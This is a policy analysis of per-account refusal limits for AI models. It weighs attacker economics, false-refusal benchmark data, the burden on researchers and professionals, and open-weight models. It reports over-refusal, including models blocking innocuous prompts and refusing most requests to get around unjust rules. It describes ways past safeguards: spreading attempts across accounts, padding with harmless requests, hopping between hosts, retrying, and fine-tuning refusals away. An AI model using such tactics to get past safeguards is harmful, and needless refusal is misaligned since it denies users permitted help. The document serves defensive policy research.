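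A lone attacker may be able to use a network of accounts without building one. The copying campaigns usually reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to them. Anthropic found one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If twelve customers split an account that costs $20, the invented price in the earlier examples, each pays about $1.70. The other eleven may never request anything Claude refuses, so one attacker could use nearly the whole refusal budget for a twelfth of the account's price. To deter that attacker, the provider would have to set the limit at about a twelfth of its original level.

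The reseller would then lose the account, so it has reason to keep such requests away from Claude. The chikungunya platform did this by using another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Its developer tested the system with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude.

Other attackers steal access. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took AI access keys from their victims' software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Any strikes from a stolen key would count against its owner. A lockout would interrupt the owner's business but also reveal the theft.

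Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. Distillers need many answers to train a copy of a model, so this probably hurts them badly. The same reduction in attempts would have a less certain effect on someone trying to get past a refusal. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, cutting 10,000 attempts to 1,000 lowers the overall chance from 63% to about 10%, but cutting a million to 100,000 leaves it close to 100%.

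### What companies report about refusals

Anthropic reports that a lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making it reveal its hidden reasoning. This resembles the search for a way past refusals. Claude rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the lab used those techniques in a larger campaign.

With a limit of 100 refusals per account, this lab would have needed about 120 accounts for the test, a small number compared with the networks in the table. If the lab had spread the test evenly over 3,500 accounts, each would have received three or four refusals, too few to trigger a lockout after five. The lab could then reuse whatever worked without repeating the search. But it was looking for reasoning transcripts to copy, and Anthropic may protect these differently from answers about weapons.

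Attackers also give up on well-protected models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another US company, which they considered less protected. Only one case of misuse in the September report, a case of copying, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The stronger safeguards probably explain part of this, but attackers may also prefer cheaper models, and undetected misuse doesn't appear in reports.

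Some misuse produces almost no refusals. A China-based studio used Claude to run thousands of fake personas on dating apps and sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, because each one looked like ordinary role-play. The fraud was visible only in the pattern across accounts and in the surrounding business.

Nobody outside the companies can see how many attempts came before a harmful success. To estimate p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for real attackers, outsiders would need the number of refusals before each known success and in series of attempts that ended without one. The estimate would be too high if a company reported only the successful series, and too low if it missed some successes. A company could publish these counts for broad categories without revealing any technique, and they would help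 show whether a limit of 10, 100 or 1,000 refusals would stop many real attackers.

### Responses other than blocking

A provider can make a successful attack less valuable instead of trying to block every attempt. For example, Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic charges for blocked requests, so honest customers can pay without receiving an answer, though the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests.

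A provider can send requests that look harmful to a weaker model. Anthropic did this with some requests when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An honest user whose question looks dangerous may still get a useful answer, while an attacker has to get past the filter to reach the stronger model. The weaker model needs its own safeguards because the attacker can try to get an answer from it too.

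In the bird flu case, classifiers blocked high-risk biology on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that over several weeks and thousands of messages, the researcher received mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given. Providers will have to repeat this assessment as their models improve, because the weaker models released next year may be as capable as the best ones now.

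A rerouted request should still count as a strike. If the provider counted only outright refusals, an attacker could keep testing the filter without approaching the limit, because every attempt would get some kind of answer.

A provider can also withhold a model until its safeguards are good enough. This makes sense when a successful attack would be so valuable, or p is so high, that any limit strict enough to deter an attacker would be too strict for honest users. But honest users then wait longer for the model's benefits, and the delay does not affect models already on sale.

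Restricting access seems to help against fraudulent accounts. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. A reseller can open thousands of ordinary accounts, but none of them would give its customers access to these models.

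## The cost to legitimate users

A user who exhausts a refusal budget can lose their whole account, whereas a user who cannot access one model can usually switch to another. The users most likely to exhaust the budget include honest people whose ordinary work looks like misuse.

### Who collects refusals

Some legitimate requests look like misuse. Toxicologists and emergency physicians ask what dose of a poison or drug is lethal. Content moderators paste in threats and slurs for the model to classify. Crime novelists need plausible murders, and chemistry students want to know why a mixture explodes. In medicine, legitimate work can overlap completely with misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts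 of snake venom.

Security staff have the best-documented complaints. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, its staff first gave the logs to leading commercial models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own servers. Under a refusal budget, they could also have lost their accounts during the investigation.

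In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Alex Stamos, whose company Corridor sells AI security software, says that White House restrictions have made models harder to use for defense. His business gives him an interest in looser rules, but Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

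Many refusals have little to do with dangerous knowledge. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, including ones that raised no separate safety concern. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help. A query budget that counted every refusal equally would penalize these users as much as people who asked for help building a weapon.

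A few accounts trigger filters constantly for no visible reason. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a news report from the model's launch, quotes a customer whose sessions nearly all set off the filter on the first message, including a message that said only "hello!". Another customer could not get help editing a security architect's résumé.

### A lockout example

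Suppose that an ordinary user sends 600 requests a month and the model wrongly refuses 0.1% of them. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. The expected number of wrongful refusals, λ, is 0.6 a month. If refusals are independent, the chance of exactly j of them is approximately

e^(−λ) × λ^j / j!

This gives a 54.9% chance of no refusals, 32.9% of one, 9.9% of two and about 2.3% of three or more. The table compares this user with a specialist and with a business that sends its customers' requests through one account.

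| User | Requests a month | Wrongly refused | Expected strikes | Locked out at 3 strikes | Locked out at 10 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 600 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 2.3% | about one in a billion |
| Specialist | 600 | 5% | 30 | almost certain | almost certain |
| Business | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | almost certain | almost certain |

At 20 requests a day, the specialist would reach the third strike in about three days and the tenth in about ten days. The business would reach its tenth in about seven hours, even though its customers are no more suspicious than the ordinary user.

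No single limit suits all three. A limit of 50 would lock out fewer than one such specialist in a thousand each month, but it would give every attacker 50 attempts per account. The business would need a limit of about 1,100. Its monthly total would normally vary by about 30 either way, so one malicious customer could add 50 refusals without anyone noticing. If the business labeled each request with a customer number, the provider could count refusals per customer, but a dishonest business could invent a new customer for every request.

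Limiting the share of requests that are refused, rather than the number, would treat the business and the ordinary user alike. But an attacker could lower that share by adding harmless requests. To stay within a 1% limit, an attacker with 100 refusals would need 9,900 harmless requests, which would cost about $70 at 0.7 cents each.

The count in the example also resets every month, which makes the limit less strict than a true budget. If strikes never expired, the ordinary user would reach ten after about 17 months on average. Resetting the count avoids this buildup, but it also gives a patient attacker new attempts every month.

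Assuming independence makes the limits look safer for honest users than they are. People who get a wrong refusal often ask again, and the model usually refuses again. If the ordinary user repeats each wrongly refused request twice and the model refuses both times, every mistake adds three strikes. The monthly chance of a lockout then rises from 2.3% to 45% under the three-strike rule, and from one in a billion to about one in 300 under the ten-strike rule. A provider can't simply ignore the repeats, because resampling attackers also repeat their requests. It could forgive one or two repeats per request, but attackers would then get a few uncounted attempts at each wording.

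### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Jordan (2026) measured wrongful refusals in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. In August 2026, six models each received 7,664 requests from ten public test sets, once and without any earlier conversation. The sets' makers had labeled 5,914 of these requests harmless. Two models from other companies judged each answer, and a refusal counted only if both agreed. Jordan recorded blocks by the provider's filter separately.

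The table gives the results for three of the harmless sets. XSTest is an older set, and OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer and harder.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by the filter | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
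| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

How often harmless requests are refused depends as much on the filter as on the model. Anthropic's safety report for Opus 5 puts the model's rate of wrongful refusals among the lowest of recent models. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 does have the lowest rate of the six models if only its own refusals count, but with the filter's blocks included, its rate is nearly 24%, the third highest. Across all the harmless requests, the filter blocked 517, or about 9%. The table leaves out the other models' filter blocks, which were far fewer or none.

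These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the test sets consist largely of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. They are a better guide to a specialist's experience, though not a precise one. The judges also tended to count too many answers as refusals. One person labeled 100 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts and disagreed with them on eight. In seven of those, the judges had counted the answer as a refusal and the person had counted it as compliant.

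Jordan then sent each refused request outside the harmful sets four more times. By the strictest count, only 2% to 15% of these requests, depending on the model, got a mix of refusals and answers. More lenient counts raised the range to between 22% and 35%. A second try would not fix most wrongful refusals, so honest users realistically risk repeated strikes.

Figures for real traffic are scarcer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Fable 5's safeguard against certain AI development work triggered on about 0.03% of queries, concentrated in 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 1% of all queries, the safeguard would have triggered on about 3% of theirs, a hundred times the average. The 0.03% figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals, but it illustrates how a low average can hide a serious problem for a few customers. Difficult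 academic questions can also trigger filters. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

Filters can improve quickly. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Most of the gain went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional researchers gained little. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the September update cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users. The founder of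 a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the company's users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Better filters can help honest users more than a higher limit. If the specialist's rate of wrongful refusals fell by 85%, the expected number of wrongful refusals would drop from 30 a month to 4.5, and a ten-strike rule would lock out about 2% of such specialists a month instead of nearly all. But a very strict limit can still lock out many honest users even when the filter is good. Sun and colleagues allowed the monitors they tested to refuse 0.5% of unrelated harmless requests. At that rate, a user who sends 600 requests a month would have three wrongly refused on average and a 58% chance of reaching three strikes.

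Training a model to refuse more reliably can also add strikes against legitimate users. In Anthropic's tests of requests about cyberattacks in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Under a refusal budget, a new model can therefore lower p and still lock out more honest users unless the provider recalculates the limit.

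### Safety researchers

People who test safeguards deliberately send harmful requests many times. Jordan's first round of tests on Opus 5 produced 790 refusals by the model and 794 blocks by the filter. If the requests had come in random order, a budget of 100 refusals or blocks would have locked the account after about 480 of the 7,664 requests. Under such a budget, researchers outside the company could not run an experiment like best-of-N jailbreaking, with more than a million queries to one model. Strict limits would obstruct the research that providers need to estimate p and to find their own mistakes.

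Researchers have lost accounts even without a published limit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and the company's bans on payment cards and email addresses made it difficult to open new accounts.

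The threat of suspension can also affect what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose less sensitive problems, delayed publishing or shared findings only with close contacts. Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up. The researchers also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely at the time.

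Two proposed commitments by AI companies would protect researchers who test their systems. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting weaknesses, such as keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. The promise would cover only civil claims, since a company cannot waive criminal law. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would also try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

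The technical part is harder, because a malicious user can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their access keys. This would also reduce the favoritism they see in companies' own access programs. But if a university has only one key, one person's misconduct could cut off every colleague, as it could in a business with one account. The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process, which helps researchers without an institution, but only after their work has been interrupted.

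The proposal has broad support among researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* mentions a March 2024 open letter supporting it, with more than 350 signatures, and notes that people who test ordinary software already have comparable protections. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to enable independent safety research.

Some companies have made accommodations for safety researchers. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. In June 2026, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. A reporting channel helps researchers who have already found a weakness,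 but they usually get hundreds or thousands of refusals before finding one. They also need permission to do that testing, and a refusal budget would have to exempt them explicitly.

### What the remedies cost

Verification lets a provider give the toxicologist a higher limit without giving it to everyone. In September 2026, Anthropic was relaxing its biology filters for vetted professionals and planned to do the same for cybersecurity. Verification works well for people with an employer and a license, but a retired chemist, a freelance security tester or a novelist may have a good reason to ask and no institution to confirm it.

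Identity checks exclude more people than professional checks do. Refugees may lack a valid passport, some people's documents no longer match their name or appearance, and others live in countries whose documents the checking company doesn't accept. If a provider demanded identification from everyone, as a strict budget per person would require, these people would lose ordinary help with letters or homework because of a risk they have nothing to do with. Requiring identification only for a few dangerous subjects would spare most of them.

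Identity checks also end anonymity. Someone asking about an overdose, an abusive partner or an illegal abortion may stop asking if the provider knows their name. A person who wants help against an oppressive authority may stop too, and Pattison and Manuali found that models mostly refuse requests from this group, among others. A record that links names to refused requests would be useful to a hostile government or a blackmailer, even if every refusal was a mistake. A provider could reduce this danger by having another company check the documents and pass on only a confirmation, but the provider would still need a lasting identifier for each user to stop anyone it locked out from starting again.

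Monitoring reduces users' privacy even without identity checks. The business technology site VKTR reports that Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several requests. The company says it uses the data only for safety, but this may not satisfy a hospital or law firm with its own duties of confidentiality. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes a planned alternative that would keep the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Retention can also help honest users, since a reviewer who can read the earlier conversation is more likely to recognize a wrong refusal.

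Weighted strikes require no documents from users and would help the ordinary programmer whose refusals fall in low-risk categories, but they would help the toxicologist far less. Weighting spares honest users in *DALock* because their typing errors rarely resemble an attacker's guesses. A toxicologist's questions, however, may be identical to a poisoner's and would then carry the heaviest weights.

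Delays are less disruptive than lockouts for people with few refusals. If the wait doubles with each refusal, from one minute up to an hour, the specialist's 30 refusals would add up to about 25 hours of waiting a month, which is annoying but better than being locked out. The business's 1,000 refusals would add up to more hours than there are in a month. Delays therefore suit individuals but need a different design for shared accounts.

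A provider could also lock only the subject that led to the strikes. The toxicologist could no longer ask about poisons, though the filter already blocks many of those questions, but could still write reports and analyze data. This seems the best default for individuals, because it stops further attempts at the same kind of goal while restricting an honest user relatively little. An attacker interested in several subjects would get a separate budget for each, so a provider would still need a higher limit across all subjects.

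Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. About 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. The reversals amount to 0.4% of all bans, but this isn't the error rate, because many banned accounts probably belonged to fraudsters who never expected to win an appeal, and some honest users will have given up without appealing. The bans also covered every kind of violation, so they can't show how accurate a rule based on refusals would be.

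If a person spent ten minutes on each appeal, handling that half-year's total would take about 65 people working full time. A three-strike rule applied to a million users like the one in the example would lock out about 23,000 of them a month, or 138,000 in half a year. An appeal also comes too late for a physician with a poisoned patient or a company under attack.

### When severe harm justifies the cost

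Anthropic justifies its broad biology filter on the grounds that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere, and that the result could be catastrophic. The company knew the filter would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it developed a more precise filter.

A rough calculation, again with invented figures, shows that whether a limit is worth its cost depends heavily on the severity of the harm it prevents. Suppose each wrongful lockout costs a user $50, so 23,000 lockouts a month cost $1.15 million. If the limit guards against a biological attack that would do $10 billion of damage, it breaks even by lowering the chance of an attack that month by about 0.0115 percentage points. If it guards against frauds that cost $100,000 each, it has to prevent about a dozen a month to break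 even.

Critics can fairly object that limits are certain to burden legitimate users but help only if attackers can't easily open new accounts. A limit that a determined group can evade for a few hundred dollars may not lower the chance of a catastrophe by even 1 in 8,700. Blocking also harms people if it delays a treatment or leaves a security flaw open. These objections are strong against strict limits on all refusals, but weaker against strict limits on a few extremely dangerous subjects that few honest users need to ask about, provided that verified users can still get access.

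How much a filter blocks and how heavily each block counts against a user's account are separate choices. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. Honest users lose some answers to this margin, and they would lose their accounts too if every block in it counted as a full strike. Counting each of these blocks as a small fraction of a strike, rather than ignoring it, would keep the protection of a wide filter and still catch someone who tests its edge thousands of times.

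## Models whose weights are public

An attacker who is locked out of closed models can run an open-weight model instead, with no provider counting requests. Chinese companies including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) publish the weights of some of their strongest models, which are only months behind the leading closed ones. Limits on a closed model therefore keep an attacker only from capabilities that open models don't yet have.

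### No counter on private hardware

Someone who runs a model on their own machine controls the software that samples its answers, so they can repeat a request as often as the hardware allows and at any temperature. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, drew 100 answers per request from Llama 2. Monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that publishes weights gives up that control permanently, because it cannot recall the copies.

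If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success (p = 0.01%), a budget of 100 refusals holds one account to a 1% risk. That budget has no effect on an attacker who runs the model on private hardware, where 100,000 attempts make success practically certain. To hold an attacker who can make ten million attempts to the same 1% risk, the model could comply only about once in a billion attempts. The estimated gap between online and offline password guessing, from 10^6 to 10^14 guesses, is similarly wide because no server limits offline guesses.

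An attacker using a model with public weights has no accounts to buy, so the expected cost of a success falls to c/p, where c is the cost of a query and p is its chance of success. AISI estimates that a test run of 100 million tokens costs about $46 on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at the developer's own prices. At that rate, 10,000 attempts of 300 tokens each would cost about $1.40. The real cost could be several times higher because generated text costs more than input. Even if p were one in a million, a success would probably cost only hundreds of dollars.

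Anyone with a model's weights can train it further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred training steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier methods of making safeguards tamper-resistant. The attacker then doesn't need to repeat requests, because p is close to 1. Refusals therefore give less protection than passwords in a stolen file, which remain as hard to guess as before. Making an open model's refusals ten times as reliable is then wasted effort, like the extra password strength that *Pushing on String* warns about.

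Attackers often don't need to go that far. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

### Companies that host open models

The largest open models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even QuantTrio's heavily compressed copy, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, requires a server with eight Nvidia H200 data-center chips. Many people therefore buy access from a hosting company instead of running the model themselves, and the host can count refusals and lock accounts just as a closed provider can.

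But the customer can move to another host that offers the same model and doesn't know about the earlier refusals. If 20 hosts each allow 100 attempts, an attacker gets 2,000, for an 18% chance of at least one success when each attempt has a 0.01% chance. A strict host also risks losing honest customers to a lenient one. A developer could require limits in its license. Kimi K3's license already places commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A clause requiring query limits might influence large hosts, but an attacker running the model on a rented server would ignore it.

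Smaller models don't need a host. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier (*Open-weight models*).

### The substitution argument

Critics of limits on closed models argue that attackers will simply use something else. The earlier cost formula can express this. If a successful answer from a closed model is worth v, and an open model gives an answer worth s at almost no cost, the attacker gains only v − s by attacking the closed model. The highest limit that makes the attack unprofitable is then about

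a / (p(v − s) − c),

where a is the price of an account. With the earlier invented prices and p = 0.01%, a provider could allow only 20 refusals per account if success were worth $10,000 and no substitute existed. If an open model already offered $9,000 of that value, the provider could allow about 220. Good open models thus make attackers easier to deter, but the provider prevents much less harm by deterring them. Once s reaches v, the limit protects nobody, and honest users still bear its costs.

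People do switch models in this way, as the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case and Hugging Face's security staff did.

### How far open models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of AI tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

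Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on its general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on hacking, and AISI does the same for GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a longer lag on those whose questions are private. Developers can train on material that resembles public tests, so the private ones are probably a better guide.

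| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

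AISI had found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models, which ordinary attackers cannot use.

Measuring how many months open models lag behind closed ones can obscure an ability that open models lack entirely. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports on a government evaluation of Kimi K3 on 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the final goal of running arbitrary code, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The evaluators had switched off the safeguards of the closed US models, so the comparison shows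 what an attacker would gain by getting past those safeguards instead of using Kimi K3.

That advantage may not have lasted long. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few months later, solved 81%. This test differs from the one Kimi K3 failed, so the higher score does not prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro could pass that one, but a provider would be unwise to rely on the old result.

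Price rarely deters attackers from using open models. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Claude and $6.12 for GLM. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

When a model's weights are public, its developer cannot count attempts but can try to make successful ones useless. Refusal training lowers the chance that the model complies, while removing dangerous material from the training data lowers the share of compliant answers that are useful. Repeated attempts then produce mostly wrong answers, though this protects less against hacking because an attacker can test each answer.

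O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms related to biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one in unrelated subjects.

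The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the original training data, so a well-equipped attacker could train for longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the conversation. No defense in the study withstood an attack that combined supplied information with fine-tuning.

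In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute, compared with about one 30th when whole documents were removed. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a model put through a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

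The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for biological models with up to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at tasks involving other proteins.

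Developers can also train a model against unwanted knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Fine-tuning their one-billion-parameter model to match one trained on unfiltered text took over 20 times as much medical text as fine-tuning a model trained on filtered text alone.

These measurements may overstate what filtering contributes. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) retested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. Adjusting the parameters in a way that took little computation and left each model's answers unchanged could erase the filtered model's advantage under fine-tuning, or even make the unfiltered model more resistant. The speed of relearning therefore depends on how the parameters are arranged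 as well as on what was filtered out of the training data. The retest used only 293 training steps, so it does not refute the results over 10,000 steps. Still, a developer should not treat complete filtering as proof of safety.

### Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied a limited form of data removal to a leading model in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material at two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts. Moonshot tested both versions on writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%.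 DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed within three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker running it on private hardware can make more than three. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would complete about 96% of them within six attempts, compared with 90.5% for the uncut version within three. The released model probably cannot complete some tasks however many attempts it gets, so the true figure would be lower, but extra attempts would recover at least part of what the cuts removed.

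One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which was already trained on an enormous amount of text. Removal is also harder for hacking because finding a flaw in a program requires much of the same knowledge as writing or repairing one. Moonshot found that hacking ability had grown along with broad training in coding. Some biological threats involve more specialized knowledge, which a developer can remove with less damage to other abilities.

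Removing training data also hurts honest users. A closed provider can give a verified toxicologist access to a restricted subject, but removing knowledge from an open model removes it for everyone. The toxicologist can supply documents or fine-tune the model to restore it, but an attacker can do the same.

### The case for open weights and against them

Open weights give people a model that no provider can take away or change without notice. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to anyone, which avoids the conflict between monitoring use and keeping data confidential. Open models are also available to people whom closed providers exclude because of where they live, what documents they have or which questions they ask. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run offline on a phone, and a New Zealand broadcaster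 that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones.

Public weights also help safety research. Researchers can repeat a refused request a million times without losing an account, and they can study a model's internal workings, which they cannot do through an ordinary paid service. AISI says some of its safety work requires access to weights.

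Despite these benefits, a mistake in releasing an open model is permanent. A company that serves a closed model can add a filter within weeks of discovering a dangerous weakness, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. The developer of an open model can improve only its next release, and attackers can keep using the old one. The developer also can't check its records to find out who misused the model.

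Defenders and attackers both gain from open models, and people disagree about who gains more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Hugging Face has an interest in open models, but its experience in July is evidence that such models can help defenders whom commercial filters block.

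The one control developers still have before release is to delay publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. While the weights stay private, a company can offer the model through its own servers, count refusals and see how people try to misuse it.

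### Whether open models make limits pointless

When an open model does a task equally well, the critics are right that a limit on closed models stops only people who don't know about the open model or won't bother to switch. Hosting companies have made switching easy, so probably few serious attackers are in this group. The objection fails for tasks that only closed models can do, such as the Chrome exploits that Kimi K3 could not complete. A limit can still deny attackers these valuable capabilities until an open model has them too.

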